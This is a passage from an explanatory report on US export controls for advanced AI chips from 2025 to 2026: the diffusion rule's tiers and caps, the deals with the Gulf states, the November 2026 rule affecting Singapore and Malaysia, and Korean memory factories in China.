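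| Universal authorisation for a first-tier company | 7 percent of the company's computing power in any one second-tier country | Depends on the company | No |

**Small orders** needed no licence. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said that they made up the overwhelming majority of chip orders, and that many came from universities and hospitals. The buyer had to buy directly from an exporter, not through a distributor, and certify that it was within its annual limit. Sellers had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a group could not get a larger allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. But thirty unrelated buyers, each within its limit, could together have brought more chips into a country in one year than the national cap allowed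 in three.

**The national cap** was the same for India as for Malta. BIS would presume approval until the licences granted for a country reached 790 million TPP, and would then refuse further applications. That total covered the whole period to the end of 2027. Applicants had to submit a purchase order, which made it harder to reserve a share of the cap without a real sale. Harithas still expected governments to step in and decide who got the chips, since the first companies to apply could use up the allowance.

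A government that gave Washington security assurances could raise its country's cap by up to 100 percent. The White House described these assurances as arrangements that would align a country's export controls, technology security and clean energy efforts with those of the United States. When the rule was published, its list of qualifying countries was empty.

The two remaining routes used validated end user status, a standing permission to receive controlled items without a licence for each shipment. **National authorisations** were open to companies from any country outside the third tier, one country at a time. Their limits rose by the quarter:

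| Period | TPP installed, per company per country | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949,500,000 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266,000,000 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899,000,000 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690,250,000 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481,500,000 | 220,000 |
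| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

BIS chose these figures to keep each company's clusters about 12 months, or one generation, behind those BIS expected the most advanced models to need. Several companies could hold authorisations in the same second-tier country, so the country could have far more than its cap.

The conditions required a company to eliminate its dependence on Chinese AI chips and advanced networking equipment, vet its staff, guard its sites around the clock and report its chips twice a year. It also needed BIS's approval to train a closed model using more than 10^26 operations, though this limit rose with the best openly published models. The rule's text is inconsistent about whether the company's government had to be involved. One paragraph makes an arrangement with Washington a condition of eligibility, while another provides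 only that the United States "may" seek assurances first.

**Universal authorisations** were for companies from the United States and the other first-tier countries, and in practice suited the big American cloud providers. A single approval let them build in any second-tier country, but no more than 25 percent of their computing power could be outside the first tier. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. An American company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s (15.8 billion TPP) could have put 70,000 of them (1.1 billion TPP) in India, more than the national cap allowed for all ordinary Indian buyers together.

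### What the cap would have meant for one Indian campus

Reliance Industries, an Indian conglomerate, had announced plans for a data centre campus of 3 gigawatts in Jamnagar, in the state of Gujarat. Harithas reports a projected investment of $20 billion to $30 billion and an expectation that the campus would use Nvidia's Blackwell processors, the generation after the H100. One of these, the B200, has a TPP of about 36,000:

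790,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 22,000

If Reliance had secured India's entire cap, it could have bought about 22,000 B200s. Nvidia's large Blackwell rack holds 72 processors and draws up to 130 kilowatts, so the chips would have filled about 305 racks and drawn up to about 40 megawatts. That is 1.3 percent of the campus's planned 3 gigawatts, or 2 percent of the power left for computing if a third went to cooling and other overheads.

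The gap is smaller when measured in money. Harithas estimates that 50,000 H100s would cost roughly $1.25 billion, or 4 to 6 percent of the projected investment. The announced budget was probably never enough to fill the campus with Nvidia racks. By either measure, though, the chips available under ordinary licences could have equipped only a small part of it.

Reliance would have needed one of the company-level routes. A national authorisation would have let it install about 140,700 B200s by 2027, enough for roughly 250 megawatts. It could also have leased space to American cloud companies with universal authorisations. The project was still possible under the rule, but most of it would have depended on decisions in Washington or on American tenants.

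The cap also allowed fewer chips of each new generation as chips became more powerful. Harithas calculates that it was equivalent to 49,900 H100s, 22,000 B200s or 13,200 of the later GB300s. He estimates that it would cover about 6,400 chips of the kind available in 2027, extrapolating from the research group Epoch AI's estimate that hardware performance doubles every 1.9 years.

BIS set the limit in TPP, so buyers could get the same computing power whichever chip they chose. For a buyer who wants a given amount of work done, 13,200 GB300s are no worse than 49,900 H100s. But the buyer falls behind competitors elsewhere, who can replace their chips without a limit. Fewer chips also fill fewer racks, which is a problem for a data centre operator who has already paid for land, cooling and a power connection. At 72 chips and the same 130 kilowatts per rack, the GB300s would have used only 24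 megawatts in Jamnagar.

### The security case

US officials had three worries about second-tier countries. The first was smuggling. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited public reports that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy chips they could not import into China. The second was that Chinese companies could rent chips over the internet without the chips ever entering China. The third was that the largest training sites would move abroad, to places with cheap electricity and government money. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) that the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries.

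The rule also grew out of the difficulty of negotiating chip licences case by case. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia had needed licences for advanced chips since 2023. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) describes how the Emirati company G42 sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as a partner after months of negotiation. Officials wanted a standard procedure that would get similar commitments without a separate deal each time. Gulf buyers already needed licences, so the new system could even be an improvement for them.

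The caps were only loosely suited to preventing smuggling. A smuggler's front company could order up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and the rule that counted orders by ultimate parent would not catch a company that lied about its ownership. Harithas offers a better defence of the caps, arguing that Washington could not police every buyer and so tried to reduce the surplus of chips that might leak.

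Chinese companies could use chips remotely by renting capacity in data centres abroad. Harithas expected ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to lease 628 megawatts of capacity by 2027, much of it apparently in Malaysia. Under the rule, BIS would have received lists of customers at nationally authorised sites, and those sites would have been barred from training the largest closed models for Chinese clients. The rule deliberately left Chinese companies free to rent computing power for ordinary applications.

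The caps fitted the third worry best, since BIS had based the company limits on the size of training clusters. This argument depends on a forecast of how soon such clusters would matter to national security, and a reader who doubts the forecast has much less reason to accept the caps. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) accepted the smuggling argument and the need to compete with China, and asked the new administration to strengthen the rule. Like Nvidia, which opposed the rule, Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome, because as an American AI developer it would have faced fewer foreign rivals with large clusters.

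### The case against the design

The rule's division of the European Union was the hardest part to defend to allies. EU law lets goods move freely between member states, but a German company could have needed US authorisation to send a controlled chip to Poland. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania objected that the rule risked "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market" (quoted in Turkel, *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls*).

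Defenders of the rule could reply that few Europeans would have noticed it. The Carnegie Endowment argued that the rule mainly affected the few countries able to build very large data centres, and a Polish hospital or university could still have placed a small order. According to SemiAnalysis data that Harithas cites, more than 75 percent of AI data centre capacity was already in the first tier. This defence answers the complaint about chips better than the complaint about status because, as Harithas observes, forbidding a country to compete is different from telling it that it was never going to win.

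Critics also objected to how much BIS left to its own discretion. Brookings said it was unclear which companies and countries officials would favour for national authorisations, and warned that a few American companies would end up rationing chips to everyone else. Harithas explains how this might happen even without favouritism. A data centre in Malaysia or India borrows heavily before it opens and must start repaying whether or not its racks are full. Its owner could lose less by leasing the building to an American cloud company that already had permission than by waiting for four US government departments to approve an application. Sullivan said that the rule gave partners greater clarity, and it did compared with the G42 negotiations, because companies could read the security conditions in advance. But governments that wanted to join the first tier had no comparable published conditions.

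The two sides disagreed mainly about how soon Chinese companies could replace American suppliers. Nvidia and Oracle, an American cloud company with $6.5 billion of investment planned in Malaysia, lobbied hard against the rule. Industry opponents argued that second-tier countries would turn to Chinese companies, and ITIF's *Export Controls Chip Away US AI Leadership* (2025) made the same argument from outside the industry. The administration answered that China had few chips to sell. Huawei did not appear to have built any data centre abroad with its own advanced AI chips, and Chinese companies were still smuggling in foreign chips.

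Figures that Harithas collected support the administration's position for 2025. Huawei's Ascend 910B performed 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, against 2,250 trillion for Nvidia's best Blackwell chip. SemiAnalysis expected China to make 1.8 million Ascend processors by the end of the year while American companies installed 14.3 million AI chips in the United States alone. But Harithas thought buyers had options besides Nvidia and Huawei. They might develop simpler chips of their own, or use Chinese AI models that are free to download and need less computing power. These alternatives would not match American technology but would be good enough for many uses. The Carnegie Endowment, which was broadly sympathetic to the rule, also accepted that American leverage could weaken once China made advanced chips in large numbers.

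Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), also writing for Carnegie, describe the rule as a compromise between controlling the technology, promoting American products and gaining leverage for deals with other governments. The last aim is hard to reconcile with the defence that the caps would hardly affect most countries. Washington could have bargained with India, Malaysia or the Emirates, whose plans required far more than 50,000 chips. The offer to double the cap was worth little to countries whose demand was well below it, probably including the Baltic states, and their governments still had to explain to voters why the United States had put their country in the second tier.

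## 2025 and 2026: how second-tier countries responded and what replaced the rule

### Objections in Europe, India and the Gulf

Days before the United States published the diffusion rule, Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, told parliament that the country would become a European leader in building "AI factories", the EU's term for its public AI computing centres. The rule put Poland in the second tier, and the Polish embassy in Washington asked the administration for an explanation (Notes from Poland, 2025). Dariusz Standerski, a deputy minister, called the tier's limit on chip imports a long-term problem but conceded that Poland was using less than 10 percent of it and that it would not hold back Polish AI in 2025 or 2026.

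The Polish Institute of International Affairs note *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025) puts the number of advanced processors in Poland at about 5,000, mostly in universities and research centres, against a cap of about 50,000. The comparison makes the cap look tighter than it was, because the cap applied only to new licences and excluded small orders.

Poland's spending plans suggest that Standerski's "long term" was about right for when the cap might have started to matter. In November 2024 the government had promised 1 billion zloty (€235 million) for AI, including a Polish language model. Harithas's estimate implies a price of $25,000 per H100, at which the whole sum would have bought fewer than 10,000 chips. A newer AI Fund was to receive 4.5 billion zloty in 2025, enough for more than 40,000 chips, which is close to the three-year cap. But the newspaper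 *Gazeta Wyborcza* pointed out that most of this was EU money that Poland would have spent anyway, and not all of it on AI.

Polish commentators were blunter than Polish ministers. Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist who had run a state-funded AI research centre, took the rule to mean that second-tier countries should forget about developing their own superintelligence.

The European Commission formally objected within days. Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič argued that selling chips to the whole EU was in America's own interest. Ten member states faced no cap and most of the other 17 were far from reaching theirs, so the Commission was mainly defending the single market rather than an urgent need for chips. PISM advised the 17 to lobby together for promotion to the first tier and to seek help from Nvidia, which also opposed the rule.

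PISM also questioned the treatment of Switzerland and Israel, though this is a Polish institute's opinion and not a Swiss government complaint.

India had more at stake than any of these countries, because the Jamnagar campus alone could have used many times the national cap. The Gulf states had needed American licences for advanced chips since 2023, so they needed an agreement with Washington whether or not the rule was removed.

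### The withdrawal and the harm done by an unenforced rule

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS (2025) argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". Steptoe's *Trump administration charts new path on AI export controls* (2025) adds that BIS would not enforce the rule while it worked on a replacement.

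The second-tier governments had been making much the same complaint since January, and the agency that wrote the rule now agreed with them. The statement is weak evidence of diplomatic damage, though, because it came from a new administration that was disowning its predecessor's work and named no country or incident.

The rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) describes what BIS enforced in the meantime. Exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to certain groups of countries that BIS watches because of national security, missile proliferation or an arms embargo. They also needed one to send them to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or another embargoed country, even if the chips were going elsewhere. Countries in a trusted group called A:5, which includes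 Poland, Switzerland and India, were exempt from the country requirement, so a Polish hospital or an Indian conglomerate could again buy Nvidia chips without a limit on quantity.

The rule had done little documented harm by then. BIS never refused a shipment under it. The country with the best-documented complaint had used at most a tenth of its allowance, according to its own deputy minister. His statement is strong evidence because he had every reason to make the problem sound worse. For four months, investors in large projects in second-tier countries could not know how many chips they would be allowed to buy. Some may have delayed decisions, but none of the Polish or EU objections cites a cancelled project.

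The remaining harm, to trust, is harder to measure. PISM predicted that the split would weaken the credibility of American digital diplomacy in the EU. Poland's known response was to ask for an explanation, which does not suggest a rupture. Still, the episode showed 17 EU governments that Washington could restrict their access to chips without consulting them, and Washington kept that power after withdrawing the rule. Companies also had to work out which parts of the abandoned rule still applied. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a lack of clarity that lasted until the formal repeal in November 2026.

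### The agreement with the United Arab Emirates

On 15 May 2025, the day exporters would have had to start complying with the diffusion rule, the American and Emirati presidents attended the unveiling of an AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a planned 5-gigawatt campus, starting with a 1-gigawatt data centre. G42, the Emirati company that had sold its Chinese holdings to satisfy the US government, would lead the project with American partners.

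The chips took another year to arrive. According to Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026), the United States approved the export of thousands of them in November 2025, on condition that the Emirates gave security assurances and set up a "Regulated Technology Environment" for the sites. Yousef Al Otaiba, the Emirati ambassador in Washington, announced the first delivery on 8 May 2026 and said that the first 200 megawatts would come online very soon. Ata's *UAE receives first batch of advanced American AI chips* reports that he described the Emirati side of the partnership as a further $1.4 trillion of planned investment in the United States over ten years and a commitment to American technology over any alternative.

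In July 2026 BIS added the Emirates to group A:5. Its reasons included Emirati investment in the United States and help during the American war on Iran, as well as the country's export controls. Poland had free access to chips, but BIS kept the licence requirement for advanced chips going to the Emirates and exempted only buyers on a list. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) identifies these buyers as Emirati government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

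G42 and Core42 keep their places on the list for only 270 days. If they have not become "U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they must apply to BIS to stay on it. Under the diffusion rule, a company like G42 could have gained access by meeting the security conditions while remaining Emirati.

### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's buyer is Humain, an AI company that the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund launched in May 2025. Nvidia announced at the time that it would supply hundreds of thousands of chips over five years, starting with 18,000. Washington gave its approval in November 2025, when the crown prince visited Trump. The approval covered 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors, while Humain expected to need 400,000 over four years, according to Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive*.

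At the 36,000 TPP of a B200, the approval can be set against the limits in the diffusion rule:

35,000 × 36,000 = 1.26 billion TPP

This is about 1.6 times the 790 million TPP that the rule would have allowed for all ordinary Saudi licences to the end of 2027. But a company with a national authorisation, the old rule's most generous route, could have installed 5.064 billion TPP by then, four times what Washington has approved for Humain so far. BIS can approve more, and Humain might never have obtained an authorisation.

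Deliveries have been small compared with the announcements. Zawya's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* reports that Humain's first shipment arrived in December 2025 and that the company plans to deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia units in three years, some of them in the United States. In August 2026 Humain began operating a system built on chips from AMD, Nvidia's American rival (The National's *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (2026)). In October it agreed with Nvidia to add 84 megawatts of computing capacity, or about 27,000 processors. About 6,000 of these were due to start work from late 2026, while the other 21,000 depended on final agreements and would not begin to arrive until mid-2027 (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026)). Humain's target for 2030 is 3 gigawatts, about 36 times the size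 of the October agreement.

Most of the 21,000 are for an American customer. As in Abu Dhabi, the host country gets the buildings, the jobs and some of the computing power, and American companies use much of the rest.

### Pax Silica

In December 2025, the State Department offered its partners Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration on AI and technology supply chains. Its seven founding signatories were the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain*, they pledged to build trusted data networks and to encourage joint work on chips, AI models, minerals and energy.

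The text offers cooperation and investment opportunities but no chip allocation or exemption from export controls. India was not a founder, but it already had licence-free access as a member of group A:5. Eleven months after Singapore became a founder, BIS began requiring licences for chips going there.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS published its replacement for the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026, with immediate effect. The timing was partly due to reports earlier that month linking Nvidia's chief executive to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Megaspeed is accused of passing more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through its subsidiaries (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). The company denies wrongdoing.

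The rule repeals the tiers, the caps, the related authorisations and the controls on the trained parameters of AI models. BIS kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

One new control requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. BIS considers that these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". It judges each application on its merits, considering how well the country's own export controls work. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) estimates that the change raises the number of countries under such a requirement from about 40 to about 45. BIS can add more countries.

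The licence requirement does not apply if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. For these sales, the seller must report the transaction to BIS the following month, including the product, quantity and parties (National Law Review (2026)). Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company has to apply for one.

The other new control concerns renting. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the site will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The same applies to companies from the other embargoed countries and from Macau. Converted with the figures for Nvidia's products, the threshold is

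12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports a similar figure of about 750. The number is smaller for newer chips, at about 333 B200s or 200 GB300s, and that many GB300s fill fewer than three of Nvidia's large racks. An operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several sites, because BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that pool their computing.

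A supplier must also find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the operator will not or cannot provide that information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the Chinese use. The control continues after delivery, so an operator that later takes on a large Chinese customer needs permission for the chips it already has. BIS made an exception for "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks products or videos for users, provided the company files a report.

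Unlike the diffusion rule, the new rule also restricts renting for ordinary purposes, except for recommender systems. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

BIS also claims that an older control had always covered chips bought for data centres where a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS advises companies that read the older control more narrowly to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about earlier projects contestable. These claims matter a good deal in South-east Asia, where operators had signed leases with Chinese tenants on the understanding that renting was legal.

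### Which countries gained and which lost

The table compares what different buyers would have faced under the diffusion rule with what they face now. The control on renting to Chinese companies also applies to all of these buyers.

| Buyer of advanced AI chips | Diffusion rule, as written | From May 2025 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, Swiss or Indian company | Licence above the small-order limit, under a national cap | No licence | No licence |
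| G42 in the Emirates | The same | Licence; exempt from July 2026 | Exempt, with a review due by April 2027 |
| Humain in Saudi Arabia | The same | Licence | Licence |
| Singaporean or Malaysian company at home | The same | No licence | Licence, judged case by case |
| American cloud company in Malaysia | Authorisation, with a limit on its share of computing there | No licence | No licence, but the seller reports monthly |

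The repeal removed the grievance for Poland, the other second-tier European countries and India. The agreements with the Gulf states replaced a published formula with bargaining. The Emirates did well from this, but they had money to invest and a military partnership to offer, and a country without either would have little to bargain with.

In South-east Asia the grievance has returned, and the new restrictions are in some ways harsher than the diffusion rule. Under that rule, a Malaysian university could have ordered 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. It now normally needs a licence to buy even one. BIS reviews these applications case by case, the same standard it adopted in January 2026 for sales of some H200-class chips to China, though Chinese buyers must meet more conditions. Other Emirati companies apply under a presumption of approval. However, Malaysia no longer faces a national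 cap, and Washington has stated a specific concern, backed by a large smuggling investigation, whereas it never gave Poland a reason of that kind.

The exemption for American buyers also makes Brookings' warning about American companies rationing chips relevant again. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*, Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies in Singapore, said the change would affect firms that rent from an American cloud provider less than those that want to own their chips, such as telecoms companies, research institutes and national AI projects. He expects new projects to be delayed by months, partly because lenders will wait until they know when the chips will arrive.

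### Singapore's response

Singapore's government did not condemn the rule, nor did it accept the description of the country as a risk. On the day BIS released the text, the government called Singapore a trusted business hub and said it did not condone companies using the country to get around other states' laws. The next day the digital minister, Josephine Teo, spoke to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* reports that they agreed to work on "practical arrangements" for Singaporean users to keep their access to American technology. The agreement provided only for further talks and exempted no one from the rule.

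Prime Minister Lawrence Wong argued that sales figures exaggerate Singapore's role. *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, on the news aggregator Head Topics, reports that Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2025 but used only about 1 percent of the chips. Most of the rest went to other countries without entering Singapore. Wong thought the country could manage a fall in this trade and was more concerned about chips for local companies and data centres.

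On 24 November, the day after BIS moved to put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, he said, "We do not enforce America's export controls." He added that Singapore would help set up a mechanism for the Americans to do so themselves. Asked whether Washington had helped with Singapore's own investigation of Megaspeed, he said it had not provided all the information Singapore requested (The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*). This is the most pointed official criticism from Singapore. If he is right, BIS penalised the country for a leak that American officials had been slow to help it trace.

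The State Department sounded much friendlier than BIS. In The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary for economic affairs, praised Singapore's cooperation and said he wanted the country to shape the standard for trusted data centres. He promised continued access for "trustworthy entities" but announced no change to the licence requirement.

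### Malaysia's response

Malaysia has more to lose because it built more data centres, many of which serve Chinese customers. *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, in The Straits Times, cites industry estimates that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. That would be about 700 megawatts, while the 333 B200s needed to reach the new threshold draw about 0.6 megawatts. Not all of this capacity runs on controlled chips, so the comparison only indicates how low the threshold is. Nvidia had required its cloud partners to limit Chinese business to 49 percent of their services, but an operator that stayed within that limit could still need a licence now.

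The risk to Malaysia's economy as a whole looks modest. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, calculated that growth in 2027 would be 0.19 percentage points lower in a worst case where data centres are disrupted for six months and a quarter of the capacity under construction is postponed (The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*). The economy grew by 5.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026. But data centres and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of the year, so losses would fall heavily on one industry.

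Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, responded almost at once, saying on 25 November, "We will comply." The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government would instruct all 117 approved data centre projects to follow the American requirements once Washington had officially communicated them (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*). He also said he had not yet seen documents proving that anyone had re-exported chips from Malaysia.

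Compliance proved difficult. Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips and had never required data centres to disclose their customers. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," Johari told parliament on 1 December, and he asked the United States for a list of Nvidia's buyers (The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*). According to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), operators will also have to declare the controlled chips they import, and Johari said this would become law. Malaysia was already tightening its own controls well before BIS put it on the list, requiring permits from July 2025 for American AI chips leaving the country.

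There was some political resistance. An opposition member of parliament asked whether Malaysia's trade agreement with the United States, which has an article on aligning export controls, would draw the country into disputes with China, its largest trading partner (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). In early December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim called the restrictions "quite worrying" and said he was seeking a common position with Singapore, Indonesia and the other members of the regional bloc ASEAN (Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026)).

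Okun and Viterale interviewed Greg Poling of CSIS for *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*. He thinks Washington is telling companies that they cannot have both high-end American chips and Chinese customers. The rule's wording is less absolute, since it allows small volumes and recommender systems and lets BIS decide on larger contracts. How far Poling is right depends on which licences BIS grants before the February deadline, and the agency has not said what factors it will consider.

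## 2022 to 2026: South Korea's chip factories in China

South Korea was in the first tier of the diffusion rule, so it never faced a cap on AI chips. Its difficulty is with the controls on chipmaking equipment, which affect it differently from the Netherlands and Japan. ASML and Tokyo Electron sell machines to Chinese customers and lose a sale when a government refuses a licence. Samsung and SK Hynix buy machines for memory factories they own in China, so a refusal can leave them unable to repair or modernise a factory that has already cost them billions of dollars.

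### Three factories

According to Korea JoongAng Daily, Samsung makes 40 percent of its NAND (storage memory) in Xi'an, while SK Hynix makes 40 percent of its DRAM (working memory) in Wuxi and 30 percent of its NAND in Dalian. The Dalian figure is the least certain, since Blocks and Files' *US clamps down on Samsung, SK hynix fabs in China* (2025) put it at about a fifth. TechNode (2022) cites an estimate that the Wuxi factory alone had 13 percent of global DRAM capacity.

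SK Hynix agreed in 2020 to buy the Dalian factory from the American company Intel for $9 billion. It took control shortly before October 2022, when the United States restricted equipment for advanced factories in China, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions on* (2026). Blocks and Files reports that Dalian makes chips with 192 layers and Xi'an makes chips with 128 to 286, so both sites reach the rules' 128-layer threshold. All three factories rely heavily on etching machines from American companies, including Applied Materials and Lam Research.

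### From a one-year waiver to an open-ended permission

Four days after the rules came out, SK Hynix said a letter from BIS allowed it to maintain its current production in China for a year without further licences (TechPowerUp's *SK hynix to Maintain Current Production at Global Fabs* (2022)). An SK Hynix executive told investors that month that the waiver covered both Wuxi and Dalian (The Asia Business Daily). Samsung received a similar waiver. BNN Bloomberg understood the waivers to allow equipment for expansion as well as maintenance.

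On the same call with investors, Kevin Noh, SK Hynix's chief marketing officer, said the company might have to sell its Wuxi machines or move them to South Korea if it could not get the equipment it needed. SK Hynix said later that day that Noh had been speaking generally about a hypothetical situation (DIGITIMES (2022)). Both companies nonetheless stopped new investment in China while they waited to learn what would follow the one-year waiver, according to KED Global.

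Exporters had already asked BIS for something more permanent. In October 2022, Kendler (2022) replied for the agency in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* that case-by-case review of licences should be sufficient for companies from allied countries. A year later BIS changed its position and widened the standing permission that Samsung had held as a validated end user since 2013 and SK Hynix since 2010. The new terms, in Federal Register (2023), covered everything under US jurisdiction that Samsung needed to make NAND at Xi'an and SK Hynix needed to make DRAM at Wuxi, except EUV machines and their parts. BIS did not change the separate entry for Dalian, which was still under Intel's name.

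The new status had no end date, so the companies could plan several years ahead. It still limited how advanced the Wuxi factory could become, because SK Hynix could not install EUV machines there.

### The request about Micron

While the one-year waivers were in effect, China was investigating Micron, the American memory maker, and threatening to ban its products. The United States asked the South Korean government to urge Samsung and SK Hynix not to make up the shortfall if China banned Micron, according to The Korea Times' *US urges Korea not to fill chip shortfalls in China if Micron* (2023), which relays a Financial Times report from April 2023. The report appeared the day before President Yoon Suk Yeol left for a state visit to the United States.

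Washington had already pressed the Dutch over the EUV machine in 2018 and 2019, although KED Global's *S.Korea wary of tougher US anti-China moves for chipmakers* called the Micron request the first known time it had asked an ally for a specific step of this kind. The request was still unusual because it concerned ordinary memory chips that the Korean companies could legally sell, whereas the EUV machine was on a control list. Washington was asking the companies to give up business to protect an American competitor from Chinese pressure.

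China barred Micron from its critical infrastructure in May 2023. Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House of Representatives committee on competition with China, then said that the Commerce Department should make sure the Korean companies did not use their American licences to take Micron's place (The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office on China's Sanctions Against Micron*). This tied the licences for the Chinese factories to a commercial question unrelated to equipment. The Japan Times (2023) also linked the two, noting that the licences gave Washington some leverage over Seoul.

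An unnamed source told the newspaper that the South Korean government would not encourage its companies to take Micron's share. This was less than Washington's request that Seoul discourage such sales, but it let Seoul avoid openly refusing either side. BIS widened the companies' status five months later, but no public evidence links the two decisions.

The factories also give China leverage. When the United States pressed South Korea in 2024 to tighten export controls on chip technology, Korean officials worried that Beijing might penalise companies with plants in China, as Fortune (2024) reports.

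### The limits on high-bandwidth memory

In December 2024 BIS began requiring a licence to export high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Samsung and SK Hynix sell, to China, with a presumption of denial. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, the foreign direct product rule extends this requirement to the Korean companies because they make all their chips with American equipment. BIS said the full package of controls was meant to impair China's ability to make advanced chips for weapons and AI (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024)).

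The rule mainly affected Samsung because it supplied older generations of HBM to Chinese companies. CSIS names Samsung as Huawei's main source of HBM. SK Hynix was selling its HBM to American companies, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Imposes Export Controls on HBM and Semiconductor Equipment to China*.

Estimates of China's share of Samsung's HBM business differ. Shilov's *Chinese companies are stockpiling HBM2E chips ahead of new U.S. export rules* cites about 30 percent of HBM revenue in the first half of 2024, while The Asia Business Daily's *US Imposes Export Controls on HBM from China* gives about 20 percent of HBM exports. The higher figure probably overstates normal trade, because Baidu, Huawei and Tencent were stockpiling in expectation of the rule.

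Some sales remained legal. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024), a notice to exporters, describes an exception for certain less advanced HBM that meets conditions on where it is packaged. The rule also did not cover HBM already packaged with a processor, and the South Korean government planned to concentrate on what was still allowed (DIGITIMES). Samsung's memory could therefore reach China inside Nvidia's H20, a processor designed to comply with the controls, but these sales also depended on US limits on Nvidia's processors. When Washington restricted Nvidia's sales to China in April 2025, The Korea Times (2025) warned that tighter limits on HBM would hurt Samsung, which had reportedly been trying to sell its memory in packaged products through its clients.

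TrendForce's *Latest US Rules Targeting Direct Export of HBM Will Hinder Development of* (2024) forecast that memory makers would supply more HBM for the H20 or turn to conventional DRAM. By August 2026, Korea JoongAng Daily reported, prices for older types of memory had risen faster than those for HBM, and chipmakers were moving some Korean production lines back to conventional DRAM. Samsung lost customers in December 2024, but the memory boom let it use the same factory space profitably, so the lasting loss was probably small.

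### Why the United States revoked the permission

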